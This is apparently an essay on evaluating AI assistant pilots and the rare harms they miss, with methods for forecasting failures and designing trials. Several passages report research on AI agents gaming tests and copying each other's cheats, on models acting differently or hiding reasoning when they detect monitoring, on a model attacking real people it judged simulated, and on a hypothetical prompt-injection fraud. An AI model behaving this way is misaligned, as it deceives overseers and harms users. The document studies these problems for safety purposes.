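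A new version of a model can also bring a new fault to everyone who uses it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It was the only significant new form of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 series, and a pilot of the previous version could not have revealed it.

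One advantage of identical copies is that a vendor can repair them all at once. OpenAI took about a day to replace the sycophantic GPT-4o update with the earlier version, and retraining 5,000 officials would take longer. But the vendor has to recognise the fault first, and a faulty answer looks less suspicious when every colleague gets the same one.

### Attackers and other people who adapt

Suppose a fraud gang would have to spend £20,000 to find wording that, when hidden in a supporting document, makes the assistant recommend paying a false claim. The gang expects to fool 1% of the officials who use the assistant before someone blocks the trick, and to make £500 each time. Attacking the pilot would bring in only £5,000, less than the gang would have to spend, while attacking the rollout would bring in £2.5 million.

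A sensible gang would therefore leave the pilot alone whether or not the assistant was vulnerable, so the absence of attacks is hardly evidence either way. Not every attacker has the same incentives, however. A foreign intelligence service might attack a small pilot in a defence ministry because of what the ministry knows. Even in its first week, an assistant built on a popular model may face attacks that people developed against that model elsewhere.

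Attackers change which questions a model receives, as well as how many. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards can make catastrophic failures much more common. If only 1 question in 10 million triggers a failure, ordinary users will seldom ask one that does. An attacker who finds such a question can ask it a thousand times a day and share it with others.

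People who mean no harm also adapt as use grows. An advice agency that helps people claim benefits has little reason to change its standard letters while the assistant reads 1 letter in 500. Once the assistant reads every letter, the agency may learn which phrases produce a favourable summary and put them in all its letters. The new letters might be clearer, which would help everyone, or they might hide facts an official needs. In either case, the assistant's error rate on the old letters no longer applies.

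There is some evidence that changes in use affect a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations and found that their rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes in what people asked may explain part of this, but OpenAI also revised the system prompt and made other adjustments during those periods.

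### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A large organisation may eventually run thousands of AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents to test whether misconduct can spread between agents.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and a correct program would always fail it. Under the instructions, agents could not tailor the program to the tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it made the program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

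Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of every program submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, but a rejected cheat also showed them a method that worked.

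Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, the share cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

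When the shared record was empty, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated, so having many teammates was not enough to make agents cheat. But a larger group is more likely to include an agent that cheats unprompted. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, a pilot with ten agents has about a 1% chance of including one that does, while a rollout with 5,000 agents has about a 99% chance. Other agents can then copy the first one, so the rollout's cheating rate per agent could be far higher than the pilot's.

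How far cheating spreads also depends on the task and the model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments show that testing agents one at a time can give the wrong answer. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would spread among agents that handle housing claims.

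### Behaviour under observation

Organisers usually watch a pilot more closely than anyone will watch the rollout, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models before their release, warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

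According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them. The report says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also says OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

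A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would. However, Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had affected a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company disclosed little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

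In a small experiment, a model cheated less often when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With Fable 5.1, the same line lowered cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

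A larger comparison from OpenAI found the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose changed its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed its performance substantially in the opposite direction. Good behavior in a trial may therefore not carry over to the rollout, but we can't assume that trials always make a model look safer than it is in real use.

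A model may also mistake real people for part of a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people.

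A pilot on real work gives a model far fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial test does. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

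Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. If it mistakes 5% of a pilot's conversations for tests, the pilot will show a rate of 0.95%, close to the true rate. An artificial evaluation that the model recognises 99% of the time will show 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate.

A pilot may lose this advantage if participants spend their time trying to catch the assistant out, or if the system prompt mentions a trial. A more capable model may also notice subtler clues. But models don't hide all their misconduct in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of two kinds of misconduct, each in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

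### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The best argument for small samples is that they can contain near misses. The rule of three and Kaur's evidential ceiling treat each trial as either a harm or no harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Anthropic team, instead measures how close a model comes to a harmful answer.

A model's answers to the same question vary, so each question has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows a particular behaviour. If the assistant leaks a claimant's details in 1 of every 1,000 answers to a question, an official who asks it once will almost certainly see no leak, while a tester who asks it 10,000 times will see about ten. The method uses elicitation probabilities measured this way to predict the highest ones in a much larger set of questions.

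1. Collect a sample of questions like those that users will ask after the rollout.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each question, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and makes differences between very small probabilities easier to compare.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the share S of questions that score at least as high.
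5. Fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b, to these ten points. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to lie close to such a line.
6. Extend the line. The highest score among n questions should be about −(ln n + b) / a, which the tester converts back into a probability.

Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.01% for the worst question in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. The line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

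| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

If testers had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 questions, they would probably have seen no leaks. The measurements still indicate that a rollout is likely to include questions that cause leaks fairly often. A tester can also estimate the chance of at least one leak by combining the forecast with the measured probabilities of the other questions.

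### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

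The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different system prompts. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

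If forecasts of the number of people harmed were also accurate to within a factor of ten, a forecast of 50 would usually mean somewhere between 5 and 500. That range is wide, but it is still more informative than a pilot that found no harm among 1,000 users, which leaves anything from 0 to 1,500 possible in the rollout.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) also got reliable forecasts in a later test, but it was an easier one. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and used a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the risk from the other 70%. If they divided the paraphrases individually, nearly every one in the 70% was a rewording of one in the 30%.

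### Whether future questions resemble past ones

Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets in their tests from the same source, so the sets differed only in size. They hope that past questions will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new purposes for it.

OpenAI's data partly support this hope. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. This method counts misbehaviour directly instead of extrapolating from near misses, but it also assumes that users will keep asking similar things. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

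Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what people asked contributed fairly little. However, they were comparing successive models on the same popular service. What people ask could change much more when use grows from 1,000 volunteers to 500,000 officials, some of whom do quite different work.

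Even a random sample can miss rare types of question. Suppose 1 question in 10,000 is in a language the assistant handles badly. A sample of 1,000 questions will probably contain none of these, so its ten highest scores will all come from other questions. The rollout's 325 million questions over three months will include about 32,500 in that language.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that such questions can make the forecast badly wrong. They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

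One proposed solution is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the model less safe. Most organisations that run pilots cannot do this because they cannot train the model.

### Which of these harms the method could forecast

The method works well for studying dangerous replies to people in crisis, because a tester can give the model the same conversation thousands of times. A pilot of 1,000 users would supply too few conversations with people in crisis, so the tester would need a larger collection from elsewhere. The tester could then estimate how often the model replies dangerously, but not how many users are in distress or what happens to them afterwards.

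The method can also forecast what happens when attackers try more requests of a known type, as in the tests with dangerous substances. But the simulated attackers in those tests did not learn from their failures. A real attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next request will soon ask questions unlike any in the sample. The method has the same difficulty with the advice agency's new letters, which cannot be in the sample because they have not been written yet.

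For correlated failures, the method could estimate how likely the present version is to misread the current rules. It can't forecast a fault introduced by the next version, or errors that go uncaught because the official's colleague has started using the same assistant.

For teams of agents, the forecast depends on what the sampled tasks include. In Vaid's teams, the rate of cheating rose from 4% to 94% when the shared record contained a cheat that had been accepted. A tester who sampled only tasks with honest records would learn nothing about the higher rate. The tester could add records that contain a cheat, but would think to do so only if they already suspected that agents copy each other.

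Being observed is less likely to change a model's behaviour if the test questions come from real work. When Williams and colleagues had a model continue real conversations, the detector labelled 5.1% of the resulting conversations as evaluations, about the same as for real use. If testers write the questions themselves, a model may detect the test and behave well every time, leaving no near misses to extrapolate from.

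## How to design a pilot that tests for harm

A pilot that tests for harm should begin with the claim the organisation hopes to make and work back to the evidence that claim needs. Organisations often set a pilot's size and length by budget instead, and only afterwards ask what the result can support. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) also recommends working backwards in medical AI, from the patient outcome developers want to improve to the data, model and tests that suit it.

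### From the claim to the number of uses

Suppose the public service wants its assistant to draft decisions on housing claims. The service makes 40,000 of these decisions a year, and its officials' mistakes seriously harm about 20 families. The managers want to show that the assistant is no worse, so they claim that it causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 2,000 uses, where one use is one decision.

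By the rule of three, supporting this claim requires about 6,000 independent decisions without a serious harm. If the pilot detects only 70% of harms, the requirement rises to about 8,600 (6,000 / 0.7). If clustering also halves the information each decision provides, it rises to about 17,000. That is more than 40% of a year's decisions, which is too many for a pilot.

The claim should start from a number of people, because the total harm from a given rate depends on how much the system is used. The service's 500,000 staff would ask the general office assistant 325 million questions in three months. If 1 in every 2,000 led to serious harm, there would be 162,500 cases.

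A plan that fails a system for a single harm also fails many good systems. If the assistant's true rate is 1 in 10,000, one-fifth of the claimed rate, there is a 45% chance of at least one harm in 6,000 decisions. Allowing a few harms requires more decisions but fails fewer good systems. The next table assumes that decisions are independent and every harm is detected.

| Serious harms allowed | Decisions needed to support "fewer than 1 in 2,000" | Chance that a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
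|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87% |
| 5 | 21,000 | 98% |

If a pilot can't include enough decisions, managers can narrow the claim. They could let the assistant draft only decisions that can't cause anyone to lose their home, such as changes of address. Or they could claim only that the harm rate is below 1 in 500, which takes about 4,300 decisions under the same assumptions, and have a second official check every refusal.

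The managers can also bring other evidence, such as the assistant's results on 6,000 old claims whose correct outcomes the service already knows. Or engineers could remove the possibility of the harm. If the software can't issue a refusal without a lawyer's approval, the managers have to show that the lawyers catch bad refusals, which is easier to test than how the assistant behaves on every kind of claim.

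### A list of harms, each with someone to look for it

People recognise a harm more easily if they have described it beforehand. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, suggests a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume that the project has failed and propose plausible reasons. Organisers can turn the answers into a list of harms before the pilot starts. For each harm, they should write down what counts as a case, where the evidence would appear and who will look for it. In its Copilot trial, the Department for Work and Pensions listed risks that it then didn't measure.

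For the housing assistant, part of the list might look like this.

| Harm | Who looks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A decision relies on repealed law | A named housing lawyer | A random sample of decisions every week |
| A letter contains another claimant's details | The data protection officer | An automatic comparison of each letter with the claimant's file |
| The service refuses a valid claim | The appeals manager | Appeals, and a sample of refusals that nobody appealed against |
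| Officials lose the ability to decide claims alone | The head of training | A test without the assistant, before the pilot and six months later |

The choice of measure matters as much as the list, and an invented example in the government's guidance shows how it can go wrong. Two groups of officials each assess about 20,000 grant applications, one of them with an AI system that helps to spot ineligible applications. The group with the system rejects 10% and the other rejects 5%. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups, so the guidance concludes that the system has not led officials to reject more legitimate applications. But the group with the system rejects about twice as many applications, so about twice as many of its rejections are overturned.

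But the officials with the system rejected 2,000 applications, while the others rejected 1,000. If appeals overturn 5% of rejections in both groups, the officials with the system wrongly rejected at least 100 applicants, and the others at least 50. Someone assigned to count wrongly rejected applicants would have noticed that the harm had doubled, but following the guidance meant comparing rates per rejection, which were the same.

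A list can't include harms that nobody imagined. For these, the guidance suggests "outcome harvesting", which means collecting evidence of any change during the project and then working out whether the AI contributed to it. In a small pilot, one person could read complaints and comments every week without using a checklist.

### Silent trials

A silent trial can expose faults before they affect anybody. The organisers store the system's output and later compare it with what happened. If the system does badly, they look for the cause, repair the system and test it again on new cases.

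*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. In development it scored 0.90 on the same scale as the sepsis model. From August to December 2020 the team ran it silently on 523 kidneys, and it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold it classified every kidney as obstructed.

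The new patients were younger, and the obstructed kidneys were more often on the right side. Adjusting the model for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to about 0.85. The team retrained the model, and it scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

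Joshi and colleagues cite this case and suggest that the team could have saved time by comparing the two groups of patients first. That comparison takes little effort and is worth doing, but here it would have missed the main fault, which was in the file format. The silent trial exposed that fault even though nobody had thought to look for it.

Silent trials can also test a product's safeguards. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it and developers examine how existing rules work for AI products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, including TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes notes. TORTUS's developer tried two safeguards, first in a simulated environment and then in shadow mode under real conditions.

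A safeguard that removes invented content worked on both simulated and real notes. Another, which resists attempts to manipulate the system, kept the simulated notes closer to their purpose but made no significant difference to the real ones, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the system. About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose without active safeguards, compared with 20% with them. However, the Airlock examined four of its seven products only in simulation workshops, so it provides less evidence from live use than the number of products suggests.

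In a silent trial, staff never see the AI system's answers, so the trial can't show how they would respond to them. They might trust a wrong answer too much or ignore a right one.

Silent trials also vary widely in quality. In a *Nature Health* review of such trials from around the world, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidelines and large differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to become mandatory and leads a project to write guidance for them. The guidance should come first, because otherwise a hospital could meet the requirement by logging a model's output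 for a month with little analysis.

Evidence from later stages is scarce too. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of how clinical AI performs after development and how hospitals monitor it. Only 18 studies met their criteria, and few of those observed a system in live use.

### Choosing sites by lot, including reluctant ones

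Once staff can see the output, the choice of sites matters. To reduce selection bias, organisers can list every office that would receive the assistant in the rollout and group the offices by whatever might change the harm rate, such as staff shortages, messy records or a sceptical manager. They can then draw offices at random from each group. If there are few difficult offices, organisers should draw extra ones and correct for the oversampling in the analysis.

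According to the government's guidance, random allocation is easier for digital tools than for most policies because an organisation controls who can use the tool and when. It can randomly choose who gets access or when each person gets it. It can also give everybody access and randomly choose who receives training and encouragement. This last design suits an organisation that can't force people to use the tool, but it measures the tool's effect only on people whose use depends on encouragement.

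Another option in the guidance is to have officials alternate between days with AI and days without it. This design needs fewer officials, but the assisted days may change how they work on the unassisted ones, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests.

An office randomly assigned the assistant may accept it but never use it. That office will record no harm from the assistant, so organisers should report how often each site used it. They should also report refusals. If 10 of the 40 offices drawn refuse to take part, the result applies to offices like the other 30, and the assistant may do the most damage in offices like the 10 that refused.

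### Independent review, and a test of the reviewers

To find errors that users don't notice, someone outside the project should check a random sample of decisions against the claimant's file and current law, without knowing which ones the assistant drafted. If the reviewer finds no serious errors in 600 of the assistant's decisions, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 0.5%. The review can't detect errors caused by information missing from the file, such as the answer to a question the official should have asked the claimant.

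Reviewers miss errors as well. Organisers can measure how many by planting some.

1. Copy 50 finished decisions and put one serious error from the list of harms into each copy.
2. Mix the copies with the ordinary decisions that the reviewers receive, and keep a record of which they are.
3. Count how many of the planted errors the reviewers catch.
4. Remove the copies, so that none can reach a claimant.

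If the reviewers catch 35 of the 50, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. A cautious planner would use 55%, which raises the number of decisions needed from 17,000 to about 22,000.

An average detection rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 25 of the planted errors were arithmetic mistakes and 25 were outdated rules, and the reviewers caught all the arithmetic mistakes but only 10 of the outdated rules. For harms from outdated rules, the detection rate is then 40%, and the claim would require 15,000 decisions instead of 8,600, even if the decisions were independent.

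A second reviewer can help. If two people each catch 70% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. In practice they will probably miss some of the same difficult errors, so organisers should test them as a pair.

Planting errors in the drafts that officials receive measures how many mistakes they catch before any harm occurs. This separate test is worth running, provided that someone intercepts the errors officials miss. Organisers should repeat it after some months, in case officials have started to check less.

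Testing reviewers with planted errors can overstate how reliably they catch real ones, because real errors may be harder to spot and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. The test also leaves out any kind of error its designers haven't thought of.

### Looking harder where errors do most damage

A random sample contains few of the most dangerous cases. Suppose 5% of housing claims come from families facing eviction. Of 1,000 decisions drawn at random, only about 50 would concern such a family. The organisers could instead review 500 eviction cases and 500 others. They might find 10 serious errors among the eviction cases (2%) and one among the others (0.2%).

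Simply adding these up gives 11 errors in 1,000, or 1.1%, which is far too high because the sample contains ten times as many eviction cases as real life. To correct for this, the organisers weight each group's error rate by its true share of claims:

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.29%

Among 40,000 decisions, that is about 116 serious errors a year, 40 of them in eviction cases. The estimate for eviction cases is fairly reliable because it rests on ten errors. The overall rate is much less reliable because about two thirds of it comes from the single error in the other group. Oversampling therefore makes the estimate for the dangerous cases more reliable and the overall estimate less so. It also works only if the organisers can identify the dangerous cases in advance and know how common they are.

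Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) used this approach in a silent trial, reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester ran an AI system on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. About 1% of such patients have a lung cancer visible on the X-ray, which would be about 138 people in this trial, but the trial was too short to identify them.

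The researchers therefore added 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. With the settings they chose, the system flagged 95.9% of these, with an interval of 95% to 97%. If they had followed up the 138 patients instead, the interval would have been about 91% to 98%. Assuming, as they did, that 1% of X-rays show a visible cancer, the system would fail to flag one in about 1 of every 2,400 X-rays. It would also flag about a fifth of all X-rays for faster reporting.

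The older X-rays included only cancers for which the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. The 95.9% figure therefore applies only to cancers that a person had already spotted, and the system may do worse on those that radiologists overlook.

### Rules for stopping

People running a pilot will look at the results as they arrive, and every look is another chance to be misled by luck. An ordinary comparison of two groups gives a false alarm 5% of the time if evaluators look once, but about 19% of the time if they look ten times at even intervals and stop at the first significant result.

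A harm-free run can also mislead. Suppose the assistant harms 1 in 2,000 claimants. A run of 6,000 decisions has only a 5% chance of being harm-free. But if the team makes a small repair after each harm and starts counting again, it will eventually get a harm-free run even if the repairs do nothing. The chance of getting one within ten attempts is about 40%.

This problem is becoming more important in Britain because the government now encourages evaluators to adjust projects as they go. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes the new edition of the central evaluation guidance as a move towards "learning how to improve in real-time". Improving an assistant during its pilot is sensible, but the team should report every attempt, not just the last.

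A sequential test stays valid however often people check the results. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of test during the Second World War. For the housing assistant, the managers might treat 1 serious harm in 10,000 decisions as acceptable and 1 in 2,000 as unacceptable. They keep a running score that starts at 1. Each serious harm multiplies the score by 5, because such harms are five times as likely at the unacceptable rate. Each decision without one multiplies it by 0.9996. They stop the pilot if the score reaches 20, and accept the claim that the harm rate is acceptable if it falls to 0.05.

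If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it is 1 in 2,000 or higher, the chance that the score ever falls to 0.05 is also at most 5%.

| Serious harms so far | Stop the pilot if they all occurred within the first | Accept the claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7,500 decisions |
| 1 | – | 11,500 decisions |
| 2 | 560 decisions | 15,500 decisions |
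| 3 | 4,600 decisions | 19,600 decisions |
| 4 | 8,600 decisions | 23,600 decisions |

A clean pilot now needs 7,500 decisions instead of 6,000 because the test allows people to check the results at any time. If the pilot detects only 70% of harms, the number of decisions in every cell rises by about 43%. The test assumes that decisions are independent, so several harms from one office on one day could stop the pilot too early. It also counts only harms that have already happened and been found.

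Some harms are serious enough that a single case should pause the pilot. If the assistant sends one claimant's medical history to another, the organisation should switch it off and find out what went wrong. Managers should list these harms beforehand and name a person who can stop the pilot without permission from those who want it to succeed.

### Stepped introduction

An organisation that has already decided to give every office the assistant can still keep a comparison group for a while. In a stepped introduction, organisers draw lots for the order in which offices start. With 20 offices, five might start in January, five in April, five in July and five in October. The organisers measure the same harms in all 20 offices from before the first start until after the last.

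Suppose serious errors in the first five offices rise from 20 to 26 per 1,000 decisions after January. Over the same months, they rise from 20 to 24 in the 15 offices still waiting for the assistant, perhaps because a new law has confused staff. The assistant then accounts for an increase of about two errors per 1,000, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all six to it.

Without drawing lots, managers would start with the keenest offices. The design's main limitation is that the last offices wait only nine months, so a harm that takes a year to develop will appear when no offices are left for comparison. The assistant can also affect waiting offices if staff move between offices or copy each other's letters, which makes its effect look smaller. With only five offices in each group, the groups may also differ by chance.

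### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

If a stage of a staged rollout has n users and no observed harms, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. A next stage that is ten times as large and lasts as long may still bring up to about 10n × 3/n = 30 harms. Because n cancels out, this upper bound is the same at every tenfold step.

| Users in the clean stage | Upper bound on the harm rate | Users in the next stage | Harms the next stage may still bring |
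|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 100,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 500,000 | 15 |

Doubling the number of users each time would limit each step to about six harms, but going from 1,000 users to 500,000 would take nine steps instead of three.

A staged rollout helps only if somebody monitors each stage. Suppose the general office assistant harms 0.3% of users every three months, and the pilot of 1,000 missed this. A direct rollout to 500,000 people would harm 1,500 in the first three months. A stage of 10,000 would harm about 30, and even if staff recognised and reported only one in five cases, managers would have about six reports and could stop the rollout. If nobody collected the reports, the rollout would continue and the 1,500 harms would only be delayed.

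Managers also need to be able to return to the old process. They have to keep it running, with enough people who can still operate it, and decide in advance what would make them switch back. The AI Airlock provides a model in its work with NHS England's Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The plan for the tool sets checks that any change to it must pass, for example on how often it invents content and how complete its summaries are. If the tool misses a threshold, the change can't go ahead. An organisation could apply the same rule before adding users. Returning to the old process can't undo every harm, however, such as the leak of a confidential file.

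Staged rollout is becoming official policy for medical AI in Britain. A national commission recommended staged rollout and continuous monitoring for new tools in September 2026, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026).

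### Reporting the result

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting the first live tests of AI systems that support clinical decisions. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its 17 items on AI and ten general ones, which include the intended users, the system's place in patients' care and the main safety outcomes. Separate guidelines cover the plan for a larger trial (SPIRIT-AI) and the report on it (CONSORT-AI), according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

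The checklist is most useful before a pilot starts, because a team that must report safety outcomes has to choose them first. But it is a standard for reporting, and a study of 30 patients could satisfy every item without revealing much about rare harms. A pilot's report should therefore also give the exposure, the detection rate with its uncertainty interval, the sites that refused to take part, the stopping rule and any changes to the system. Under the British guidance, evaluators should also state which AI model the project used.

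### Cost, delay and the ethics of exposing people

Reviewing 17,000 housing decisions would cost £170,000, at 15 minutes each and £40 an hour. That is a small sum for a national service, and about the cost of three or four wrongful evictions at the earlier figure of £50,000 each. But many AI projects have small budgets. King (2024), in *If government is serious about digital transformation and AI*, notes that the British government had committed £32 million to nearly 100 of them, or less than £350,000 each on average. A full review would use about half of that.

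King, a researcher at the think tank Reform, replies that tight budgets make it more important to find out what works. He points out that in 2019 the government had fully evaluated only 9 of its 108 most complex projects. This is a good argument for evaluation in general, but a small project can't pay for 17,000 reviews. It can make a narrower claim or share the work with other projects. If ten councils use the same version of an assistant and each reviews 1,700 decisions, together they reach 17,000, and the larger number of offices also reduces clustering.

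Delaying deployment can cost more than review. If full deployment saves £50 million worth of time every three months, as assumed earlier, three-month stages of 10,000 and then 100,000 users would forgo £89 million over half a year. Two-week stages would reduce the loss to about £14 million. At a harm rate of 0.3% a quarter, two weeks with 100,000 users would still produce about 46 harms, and staff would report about nine of them if they report one in five. Short stages are therefore a reasonable compromise for harms that appear at once, but they do little to reveal harms that take months to appear.

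The ethical objection is more serious. Officials can decline to join a pilot, but a family applying for housing support usually has no say in whether an assistant drafts the decision. A silent trial avoids most of this problem, and so does having a reviewer check every decision before it is sent. The pilot then counts the harmful decisions that officials would have sent, and no family receives one. The Nigerian study of health workers followed this principle by having a physician treat every patient. However, nobody learns what a wrong decision would have led to, and officials may take less care if they know that someone will check their work.

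The objection is strongest for difficult sites, because the assistant is most likely to do damage in an understaffed office. But the rollout will reach that office anyway, when fewer people are watching. If managers think the assistant is too dangerous to try there with a reviewer present, they shouldn't install it there without one.

Silent trials raise an ethical problem because the system may correctly detect an illness that the doctor has missed, while the researchers keep its output hidden. The patient could die as a result, but showing the doctor every alert would end the silent trial. One solution is to have a clinician outside the treating team check the most urgent alerts each day, with authority to intervene. The researchers should report each intervention, since it changes the outcome they are judging the system against.

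## Monitoring after the rollout

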